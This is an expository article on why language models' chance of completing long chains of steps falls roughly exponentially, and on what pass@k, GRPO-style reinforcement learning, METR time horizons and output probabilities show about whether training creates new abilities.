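# Combinatorial explosion and the effective absence of deep compositions from a language model's output distribution

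## Base models, compositions and the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

A large language model can perform every step of a task fairly well and still almost never complete a long chain of those steps, because each added step is another chance to go wrong. Developers often train such a model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and rewards for correct answers shift its behavior. Afterward, the model sometimes completes chains that it almost never completed before. Some researchers hold that the training only makes the model do more often what it could already do, while others hold that it produces new abilities. Much of the disagreement concerns behaviors whose probability before training was above zero but too small for anyone to have found them by running the model repeatedly.

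### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole output y, made of tokens y₁ to y_T, is the product of these token probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens in view:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

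If a model gives the first token of a short answer a probability of 0.9, the second 0.8 and the marker that ends the answer 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.68. The letter π stands for "policy", meaning the model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs, given a prompt.

Sampling from that distribution means picking a token at random according to the computed probabilities, appending it to the text, computing new probabilities and repeating until the end marker comes up. A second run on the same prompt will usually give a different output. The number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different sequences of 100 tokens. The standard final layer of a language model gives every token some positive probability, so in principle the model could produce any of these sequences, although common sampling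 settings exclude the least likely tokens by setting their probabilities to zero. Knowing that a model could produce a given output is therefore of little use without knowing how likely that output is.

In this dispute, the "base model" is whatever model the reinforcement learning starts from. Many people use the term more narrowly, for a model that has only been through pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pretrained models for their mathematics experiments, but their programming experiments started from models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions. What a base model lacks depends on whether it has had this tuning.

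### Primitives, compositions and depth

Let g be the operation that removes the vowels from a string, and let f be the operation that collapses any run of the same letter into a single one. Then g turns "banana" into "bnn", and f turns "bnn" into "bn", so f(g(banana)) = bn. Applying f first gives a different result. It leaves "banana" unchanged, because no two adjacent letters are the same, and g then gives "bnn".

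Each operation is a primitive, a single step or skill that forms part of a task. The task f(g(x)) is a composition because f acts on the result of g. Depth is the number of primitives in the chain, here two. If h doubles every letter, then h(f(g(banana))) = bbnn has depth three. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 25 such functions in its experiments, including these three. They allow 625 ordered chains of depth two and nearly ten million of depth five, so examples can cover only a small fraction of the deeper chains.

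A model can fail at f(g(x)) in two ways. It may get one of the primitives wrong, for instance by leaving in a vowel it should have removed. Or it may perform the primitives correctly but chain them incorrectly, by stopping after g or applying f to the original string instead of the output of g. A count of single-step errors predicts only the first kind of failure.

Outside such toy tasks, researchers have no given list of primitives. Qu (2026) points out in *Primitives and Paths* that a natural reasoning problem can usually be decomposed in several valid ways, and that measurements of whether a model "has the primitives" depend on which decomposition the researcher chooses. This is a major reason the cleanest experiments on the question use artificial tasks.

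### Training on outcomes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs problems whose answers a program can check. The model samples an answer, normally after writing out some reasoning. The program compares the final answer with the correct one, or runs tests if the answer is code, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average reward over the training prompts.

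This kind of reward, which depends only on the final answer, is called an outcome reward. A solution with four correct steps and a wrong fifth gets 0, the same as gibberish, while a lucky guess after faulty reasoning gets 1.

Many of the experiments in this field use an RLVR algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. It works on one prompt at a time:

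1. The model samples a group of answers to the prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. The checker gives each answer i its reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm computes an "advantage" for each answer, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).
4. It changes the parameters so that the tokens of answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the tokens of the others less likely.

If one answer in a group of eight is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct answer therefore gets a large advantage, about +2.65, while each wrong one gets about −0.38. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt.

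Now suppose all eight fail. Every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. The algorithm does not favor any failed answer over another, even if one went wrong only at the last step. The advantages are also 0 when all eight succeed. *RePO* (2025) lists this as a limitation of GRPO on tasks that are much too hard or much too easy, and Yuan and colleagues drop such problems during training. Some versions of GRPO keep the model near its starting point by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty still acts on a group that fails entirely, but it carries no information about how to solve the problem.

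If each answer succeeds with probability p, all 16 answers in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^16. At p = 0.05, this happens to 44% of groups, and training makes progress on the rest. If p is one in a million, it happens to 99.998% of groups.

A model can nevertheless improve on a problem it always fails. It uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update from an easier problem may raise its chance of solving the harder one, until some group of attempts contains a first success. One of the main aims of the experiments is to find out whether this happens, and from which starting points.

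Researchers often compare RLVR with a simpler procedure called rejection fine-tuning (RFT). The model samples answers to a set of problems, a checker removes the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction. The cycle can repeat with the improved model. Like GRPO, RFT learns nothing from a problem if every sampled answer is wrong. When only some are wrong, GRPO makes the tokens of those answers less likely, whereas RFT discards them. GRPO also usually samples new answers as the model changes, while RFT trains on a large batch before sampling again.

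### Counting successes with pass@k

To find out what a model can do if someone lets it try repeatedly, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Let p be the model's success probability on one problem, adding up every output that the checker would accept. One sample fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

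pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem with probability 0.01 per sample, pass@1 is 1%, pass@100 is about 63% and pass@1000 is above 99.99%. If the probability is one in a million, pass@1000 is 0.1%, and an even chance of at least one success takes about 693,000 samples.

Whether a model counts as "unable" to do a task thus depends on k, the number of samples drawn. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a five-step task on which a model gets each step right 30% of the time, so its chance of completing the whole task in one sample is p = 0.3^5, or about 0.0024. They class the task as one the model cannot do, because p is below 0.023, a cut-off they derive from seeing no success in 128 samples, and they write that sampling 128 times would yield nothing. But their own formula gives a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 samples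 and a 92% chance in 1,024, the number Yue and colleagues used on some of their benchmarks. A researcher who drew 1,024 samples would therefore probably conclude that the model can do the task, while one who drew 128 would probably conclude that it can't.

Raising k without limit does not help either. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k, even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution. They also had to check by hand whether correct final answers to hard mathematics problems came from sound reasoning, since a model is more likely to guess the answer when it has many attempts.

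Published pass@k figures are averages over a set of problems, so two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k at larger k. Suppose model A always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while model B solves each half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at k = 10 model A is still at 50% and model B has reached 99.9%. Training that makes likely successes nearly certain and pushes the probability of unlikely ones toward zero will therefore raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at large k.

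### The dispute

Yue and colleagues compared released models before and after RLVR and concluded that the training makes a model quicker to sample correct answers its base model could already reach, without adding new reasoning patterns. Yuan and colleagues, however, concluded from experiments with nested string functions that reinforcement learning teaches a model to compose its primitives in ways the base model could not.

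Later work does not consistently support either side. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, trained a model on symbol-rewriting data they knew completely. They also found that after reinforcement learning the model solves problems that the pretrained model rarely solves, even with far more samples. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning helped a model solve longer chains of arithmetic problems only when it had already seen some worked compositions, not just the single steps. The paper notes the tension with Yuan's result.

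Several researchers have questioned the choice between eliciting capabilities and creating them. Wang and colleagues accept that RLVR may teach no new knowledge, but argue that it creates the ability to produce whole solutions by making each step more reliable. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) grants that reinforcement learning can take part in creating capabilities, but credits the larger system of rewards, search, interaction and new information around it. Qu argues that the answer depends on whether the base model can perform the primitives and whether it ever samples a complete solution within a feasible budget. That seems right, and it explains why studies of different tasks reach opposite verdicts, but it doesn't settle whether a base model that produces a solution with a probability of one in a billion already has the capability.

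### The argument in three premises

An example from a LessWrong discussion of the Tsinghua paper (the study by Yue and colleagues), on a web forum where much writing on AI safety appears, gives the case for real additions in its plainest form. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the rest. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, too rarely for sampling to be practical, yet the model may do it reliably after reinforcement learning. A million samples is in fact affordable when the answers are short, but at 40 steps the figure is one in a trillion. Spelled out, the argument runs:

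1. A base model's chance of completing a composition falls roughly exponentially with depth, so that beyond some depth no practical number of samples would contain a complete success, even if the model performs each primitive fairly well.
2. Training with outcome rewards can make some of these deep compositions reliable all the same, because it can begin with primitives or shallow compositions that the base model completes often enough to earn rewards, and the improvement carries over to greater depth.
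3. A behavior that no practical amount of sampling would have turned up is not one that the base model already had, whatever its exact probability.

Conclusion: reinforcement learning can give a model abilities that its base model lacked, even where the base model had every primitive.

If errors at each step are independent, a model's chance of completing a chain is the product of its step probabilities, which falls exponentially with the chain's length. Experiments can test this by comparing success on whole chains with accuracy on single steps. If errors cluster because the model fails at every step of a problem it misreads but rarely fails on one it reads correctly, success falls more slowly. If the model cannot chain its primitives at all, success is far lower than the product.

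Theorems and controlled experiments, where researchers know which primitives and compositions the base model has practiced, address the claim about training. The claim is only that training can succeed. In Qu's experiments, three small models performed each primitive almost perfectly but produced no complete solution to the test problems, and GRPO improved only one of the three models.

Large-sample comparisons of released models test whether the situation in the first premise arises in practice. If a base model finds the same solutions as the trained model within a thousand samples, training has amplified successes the base model could already produce, and the argument does not apply to those problems. A thousand failures do not show that the base model cannot succeed, since they are compatible with a success probability of up to about 0.3%.

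Experiments alone cannot establish the third premise, because it concerns what should count as having an ability. Relevant considerations include what output probabilities show about a skill and how much selection is needed to make a rare behavior common. Someone could accept all the claims about decay and training and still maintain that the base model already had the ability, in the form of its primitives.

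## How success probability falls as steps are chained

The claim that deep compositions are exponentially rare rests on a multiplication. Part of it holds for any model, and part depends on assumptions that experiments can check. Suppose a task has one correct plan of n steps, and the model succeeds only if it follows that plan and gets every step right. By the chain rule of probability,

P(success) = P(right plan) × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

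where qᵢ is the probability of getting step i right, given that the model has the right plan and made no mistake in the earlier steps. This is the rule that multiplies token probabilities, applied to steps. If several plans would work, the model's success probability is the sum of one such product for each.

The plan factor covers mistakes in chaining, which are not counted as single-step errors. A model that performs every step with 99% accuracy but finds the right plan in only one attempt out of ten completes a 20-step task about 8% of the time. When the prompt names the operations in order, as it does for nested string functions, the model only has to follow them. On an open mathematics problem, finding the plan may be the hardest part, and the probability of finding it may shrink with depth because a longer plan involves more choices.

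People usually quote a simpler formula, qⁿ, which Wang and colleagues used for their five-step task. Besides a settled plan, it assumes that the steps are equally hard, so that one number q describes them all, and that they are independent, so that success on the earlier steps does not change the chance of success on the next. A researcher can measure q on isolated steps and raise it to the power n only if both assumptions hold.

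The chance that a chain succeeds falls at least exponentially with its length n if every step's success probability qᵢ stays below some fixed number c smaller than 1. The chance is then at most cⁿ, however unequal the steps are. But if steps become more reliable as the chain goes on, the chance of success can fall much more slowly. Suppose the first step succeeds with probability 1/2, the second with 2/3, the third with 3/4 and so on. A chain of n steps then succeeds with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 4.8% for 20 steps. If every step had probability 1/2, a 20-step chain would succeed about once in a million attempts.

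### Many sequences and small probabilities

"Combinatorial explosion" can refer to the growing number of candidate sequences or to the shrinking chance of completing the right one. If each of n steps offers b options, there are bⁿ possible sequences, so ten options per step give 10²⁰ sequences at 20 steps. This number depends only on the task, not on the model's ability.

The chance of success depends on q, the probability the model puts on the right option at each step. For a solver that picks at random among b options, q is 1/b. With ten options at each of 20 steps and only one correct sequence, that solver has a one in 10^20 chance of finding it. A model that picks the right option half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts, which is about 10^14 times better than random. At 99% per step, the model usually succeeds, although the number of wrong sequences is the same.

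The large number of possible sequences makes blind search difficult and prevents any data set from including them all, but it does not show that a model rarely outputs the right one. A model with an independent 90% chance of applying each of Yuan's string functions correctly would complete a randomly chosen chain of depth five 59% of the time, even though millions of chains are possible.

### Twenty steps at 50% and at 99%

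In the LessWrong example, each of the 20 steps has a 50% chance of success, so the chance of completing all of them is exactly one in 1,048,576 (20 bits, in information theory). If training raises the accuracy of each step to 99%, the chance becomes 0.99^20, or about 82%. Nearly doubling the accuracy of each step therefore makes success on the whole task about 860,000 times more likely.

Solving qⁿ = s for n gives the longest chain a model can complete at a target success rate s, n = ln s / ln q. The last column of the table uses s = 50%.

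| Accuracy per step | Success at 5 steps | Success at 20 steps | Success at 100 steps | Steps at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% | about 10^−30 | 1 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

When the error rate per step falls tenfold, the achievable length grows about tenfold. A benchmark of single steps would show only a small gain from such a drop, such as a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9%.

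A commenter in the same LessWrong discussion agreed that gains on multi-step tasks might be exponentially larger than gains on single steps, but argued that they would still reach a ceiling soon if all the training does is make single-step successes reliable. The formula supports this. If the model always fails on 5% of the steps it meets, training that only makes existing successes reliable can raise step accuracy to at most 95%. The chance of completing the whole chain is then about 50% at 13 or 14 steps and 36% at 20. The 20-step figure is far better than one in a million, but more training of the same kind would not raise it further.

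The commenter worried more about whether reinforcement learning could drive recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, because even a high ceiling would limit that process. Another participant objected that a sufficiently broad distribution contains any feasible solution, so it would be a large change to turn successes that appear only after an extremely large number of attempts into first-try successes. The ceiling depends on how rare a success can be and still count as one the model already has. If steps that the model gets right once in a billion tries count, the 5% in the example may shrink to almost nothing.

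### When the prompt supplies the plan

Versions of the multiplication argument circulated well before the current dispute. In a 2023 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun showed a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", which based its case on compounding errors. That same year, Dziri and colleagues found in *Faith and Fate* that Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, perform worse on multi-step questions as the number of steps grows.

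In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived the length formula by assuming, much as LeCun did, that each step has the same independent chance of being correct and that the model never corrects its own errors. They then tested models on a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in it. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers ran seven models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

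All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every turn right through turn 15. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69. A 50% chance at turn 15 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. The first turn may have been easier than the others, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number. But accuracy also kept falling over later turns, which contradicts the assumption of a constant q.

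To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even when the whole history was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so the length of the text alone caused some of the decline. The largest models they tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, showed almost none of this decline. Errors in the history lowered accuracy further in every model, including the largest. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make new mistakes when its earlier ones are in the context.

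Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, does not make the chance of an unbroken run of correct steps fall faster than qⁿ. Each factor in the product assumes that all earlier steps were right, so the model's behavior after a mistake has no effect on the result. Suppose a model errs on 1% of turns until its first mistake and on half of all turns afterward. Its chance of 20 perfect turns is still 82%. Its average accuracy over those turns is about 94.6%, and raising that average to the 20th power would give a prediction of only 33%. Self-conditioning therefore makes predictions from average accuracy too pessimistic. The decline in accuracy on error-free histories does lower the chance of a perfect run. Self-conditioning is harmful on tasks that allow repairs, because it makes a model less likely to recover after a mistake.

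"Thinking" models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, did not show the effect. The accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to solve the task instead of continuing a pattern. Another possibility is that the setup removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn without it. Deleting the earlier history also helped non-thinking models, which at least partly supports the second explanation.

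The same researchers also put all the words into a single turn and measured the longest list a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six words. GPT-5, with thinking, reached 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the steps were independent, these three lengths would correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step would account for an 18-fold difference in length. Addition is an easier test than true composition, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, whereas each step of a composition needs the result of the one before.

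DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100 steps. Comparing the two models mixes the effect of reinforcement learning with the effect of having room to calculate, because DeepSeek-V3 had to answer without any written reasoning.

### Same depth, different difficulty

The product formula depends on the number of steps, and researchers don't always agree on what a step is. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked models questions that combine several historical dates, such as which of four events happened after a given one. They measured depth by the number of facts involved, which is not quite the number of chained operations. Before scoring a question, they checked that the model got each fact right under several phrasings and could answer each sub-question separately. If models failed only by getting a fact wrong, they should have answered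 nearly all the remaining questions correctly.

Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR, made no errors on 17 simple comparisons of two events. With four facts, it failed 38.5% of the questions about which events came later and 92.9% of those that asked for a full ranking. This gap was 54 percentage points at the same depth, and the largest gap among all the models tested was 66 points. Tasks with the same number of facts can differ in length and difficulty: a ranking of four events has 24 possible answers, and a single misplaced event makes it wrong.

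These rates come from very few questions; the 54-point gap is based on groups of 13 and 14. They are probably also too high, since 28% of the 251 apparent failures that Yu and colleagues reviewed from related tests were problems of format or scoring. But errors of that size do not explain why one kind of question was so much harder than another. If a curve of success against depth combines several kinds of task, its shape can change simply because the mix changes.

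The effect of depth also depended on how much the model could write. In the main test, the models had to reason in one to four sentences. When Yu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B think for up to 16,000 tokens, its failure rates at depths four, six and eight were 29%, 19% and 23%. Without thinking, its failure rate had risen from 57% at depth four to 92% at depth eight. With thinking, the failure rate was only 4% on ranking questions, previously the hardest kind, but still 53% on questions about later events. A steep fall in accuracy with depth when answers are short is therefore weak evidence that the model would rarely succeed if it wrote out its steps.

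These results include little data on pretrained models, because fewer than five questions at any depth passed the preliminary checks. Llama-3-8B gave no stable answers about the individual facts. A score of exactly zero suggests that the required answer format was part of the problem, since a model without instruction tuning may not follow it. For such models, the experiment does not distinguish missing facts from poor formatting, and it does not measure how well they combine facts.

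### Error correction

In the product formula, any mistake is final, but a model that writes out its reasoning can notice an error and go back to fix it. Suppose the model gets a step right with probability q and, when it fails, detects and repairs the mistake with probability r before moving on. The step then ends up correct with probability q + (1 − q)r. If q and r are both 90%, this probability is 99%, and the chance of getting through 20 steps rises from 12% to 82%. The chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but much more slowly.

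Measuring q from first attempts at isolated steps will underestimate the success probability p of a model that checks its work, because repairs within a single output also count toward p. For such a model, qᵢ is better read as the probability that step i is correct by the time the model relies on it.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, contains some evidence that this ability has grown. It compares 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 runs by a newer model. The newer model was markedly better at adapting after a mistake, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had not worked. Both models still struggled in settings without clear feedback, which fits the formula because r can only be high if something reveals the error.

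A model can also correct errors across attempts. *Algorithmic Thinking Theory* (Bateni, Lattanzi and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment by Huang and Yang on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Choosing the best of 32 independent attempts gave leading models an accuracy of 32% to 38%. A procedure in which the model drafted a solution, checked it and revised it solved five of the six problems. The best-of-32 baseline could fail by choosing a wrong answer when a correct one was available, which pass@32 could not. The figures therefore do not show that repeated sampling would have missed those solutions.

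The formula for pass@k assumes that attempts are independent, but they aren't when the model can read its earlier ones. In the simplest version of the theory that Bateni and colleagues propose, an attempt succeeds with probability p if the context contains no correct solution and with a higher probability q if it contains one. The first complete success still takes about 1/p attempts on average. The researchers suggest extending the theory to partial solutions for very hard problems, where even one complete success may be out of reach. If something could recognize a correct first half and the model could save it and continue from there, the model would only have to get one half right at a time. For the 20-step task at 50% per step, each half would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

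### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

An agent here is a model that works with tools, such as a computer where it can run code. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to the agent's results crosses 50% success.

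These horizons have grown quickly. In early 2025, the best model in METR's original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because the test contained few long tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours made with those tasks were unreliable.

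On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

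Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the continuous version of qⁿ to explain how success declines with task length. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human working time, so its 50% horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. A half-life of 59 minutes would mean a 49% chance of completing any given hour of work, and a half-life of 40 hours would mean about 98%. If the reported work week also refers to 50% success, agents would have gone from 49% to about 98% in under two years.

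A constant failure rate also implies that the horizon for 80% success should be about a third of the horizon for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's study found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones across its models, so success starts to fall earlier than a constant rate would predict. Human results depart from a constant rate more clearly. People succeeded about 50% of the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still succeeded more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant rate would give 0.4% (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, apparently a slip).

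Ord changed his mind in February 2026, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as it gets further into a task. He drew on a reanalysis of METR's data that used the Weibull curve, in which the probability of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)^κ). Here λ sets the time scale, and the failure rate falls over time if κ is below 1, stays constant if κ is 1, and rises if κ is above 1. The estimates of κ were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. At 0.6, a task twice as long as the 50% horizon has a 35% chance of success, compared with 25% under a constant failure rate. Ord also noted that the data are not enough to determine which curve to use at high success rates. The Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's own curve gives.

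However, a curve of this shape can also arise if the failure rate stays constant within each task. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on half of all tasks and 81% on the other half. The average is 90%, which under the simple formula gives 12% success at 20 steps. The actual success rate is 42%, because the agent completes most of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones. Failures cluster in the harder tasks, so nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier group, and the overall curve flattens as though the agent were becoming more reliable. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

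Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success curves of the kinds fitted to METR's data cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however precisely researchers measure the curves. Repeated runs of the same task can help. If an agent fails at a constant rate and completes a task with probability p, the probability that two separate runs both succeed is p², as is the probability that one run succeeds on a task twice as long with the same failure rate. The chance that two runs both succeed should therefore equal the chance that one run succeeds at double the length, even if some tasks are harder than others, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. The length at which the two chances are equal will be more than double if the failure rate falls within tasks, and less than double if it rises.

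In METR's data, Zhao's median estimates for the most capable models put the match early, at about 1.3 times the length in the older of two data releases and 1.4 times in the newer. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model, and for five leading models in the older release, the results favored a rising rate. The newer release is less clear, because the result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR had timed humans on.

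Zhao's estimates depend on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, such as the assumption that runs of the same task fail independently. The estimates also don't show whether agents become more likely to fail as they go on, or whether tasks that take humans twice as long are more than twice as hard for an agent. Zhao suggests testing agents repeatedly on progressively longer opening portions of the same task, so that the length varies while the task stays the same.

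Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of cases all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. An average success rate of 10% on long tasks may therefore mean that the agent nearly always completes a tenth of them and almost never completes the others. If so, extra samples would help little, and the average would be almost useless for estimating how improbable success is on the tasks that the agent fails.

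## What the probability of an output does and does not reveal about a skill

A model's chance of writing any particular solution is tiny, even for problems it solves easily. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured the length and token entropy of models' answers to mathematics problems. Token entropy is the average uncertainty about the next token, and multiplying it by the answer's length gives a rough idea of how improbable a typical answer is. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 solved 94% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test set. Its answers averaged 4,125 tokens, with an entropy of about 0.35 nats per token. The product is about 1,440 nats, so a typical answer had a probability of around 10^−627.

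The model succeeds anyway because an enormous number of texts are correct. They differ in wording, method and the order of the steps, and the checker accepts them all. The success probability p in the pass@k formula is the sum of their probabilities.

The probability of one known solution is easy to compute, since the model only has to process the text once. It gives a lower bound on p, but for long answers the bound is usually far too low to be useful.

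### Positive probability for every text

To choose the next token, a language model gives each token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(zⱼ) over all tokens j)

An exponential is never zero, so as long as the scores are finite, every token has a probability above zero, and so does every finite text. But a token that scores 20 points below the top one has a probability of at most about two in a billion, and a text that needs ten such tokens has a probability of at most about 10^−87.

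Strict support, the set of outputs with positive probability, therefore includes every proof and every string of nonsense that fits within the length limit. The same is true of an untrained network with random parameters, so a solution's presence in the base model's support is no evidence that the model can find it. For this reason, Wu and colleagues count a problem as accessible only if p exceeds a threshold under stated sampling settings. Their definition makes effective support precise, but someone has to choose the threshold.

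### Sampling settings and prompts

A model's probability of success can depend heavily on the sampling settings. A temperature of τ raises every token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a solution requires ten choices between two tokens, and the right token has a probability of 0.2 each time. At temperature 1, the model gets all ten right about once in ten million attempts. At temperature 0.6, the 0.2 becomes 0.09, and the chance drops to about one in 28 billion. If the right token has a probability of 0.8 instead, the same change in temperature raises the chance of getting all ten right from 11% to 39%.

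Truncated sampling can reduce a probability to exactly zero. A common version, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their total probability reaches a limit such as 95%. If a solution depends on one token with a probability of 3% and the alternative has 97%, the alternative reaches the limit alone, so the model never produces the solution. Without truncation, 128 samples would have a 98% chance of including it. Yue and colleagues sampled from both base and trained models at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p limit of 95%, so their results describe the models under those settings.

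A model's success rate also depends on how its answers are worded. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained with GRPO, on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The trained model consistently began its answers with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its success rate from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the way to the trained model's 19.3%. A rule that also inserted "Wait" after this opening cut the rate to 0.26%. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found a larger benefit from openings. A base model that continued an opening written by its trained counterpart was about as accurate as that counterpart.

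Base models without instruction tuning are especially sensitive to the prompt. Yue and colleagues gave them no worked examples, so that both models in each comparison would get the same prompt. They noted that the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers as a result. A low success rate under such a prompt may be partly due to the model writing the wrong kind of text.

### Correct answers by luck

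If a checker looks only at the final answer, p also includes lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random would be right once in a thousand attempts on average, and would have a 64% chance of at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts. Guessing matters most for deep compositions, because its success rate does not fall with depth. With a thousand possible answers, a random guess is about a billion times more likely to be right than a 40-step chain with a 50% chance of success at each step.

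Yue and colleagues tried to remove problems that a model could guess. They asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer the 30 AIME problems from 2024 without any reasoning, and discarded those it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time, which left 18. They then read every correct solution to the hardest of these, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved seven such problems. One case was ambiguous, and the model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for five of the other six. For the trained model, the count was four out of six. Luck therefore explains some of the rare successes, but probably not most of them.

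Even a solution that passes inspection may depend partly on luck. The paper prints two base-model answers as examples of correct reasoning, one of them to a problem about a town of 900 residents and the things they own. In that answer, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct. The model used a sound method rather than guessing, but a check of each step would have rejected the solution.

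### What an average over tokens can hide

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text, averaged over its tokens. For a text y of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of ln P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Perplexity equals 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of a fair coin flip at every token.

Yue and colleagues used perplexity to argue that the solutions of a model trained with RLVR already existed in the base model's distribution. They picked two AIME problems at random, drew 16 answers to each from the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 16 from the RLVR-trained version, and computed the perplexity of every answer under the base model. The perplexities of the trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, and they concluded that the base model was highly likely to generate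 such answers. Two problems are a very small sample, but *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports the same tendency on several benchmarks, with the perplexity of the model's answers under the base model falling as RLVR proceeds.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper objected that low perplexity means only little information per token. If the trained model often repeats parts of the question, the base model predicts those passages almost perfectly, and the average surprisal per token falls even if the important steps are as surprising as before. For example, a 500-token answer with a total surprisal of 250 nats has a perplexity of 1.65. Adding 500 tokens of perfectly predictable repetition lowers the perplexity to 1.28, although the original steps are no more likely.

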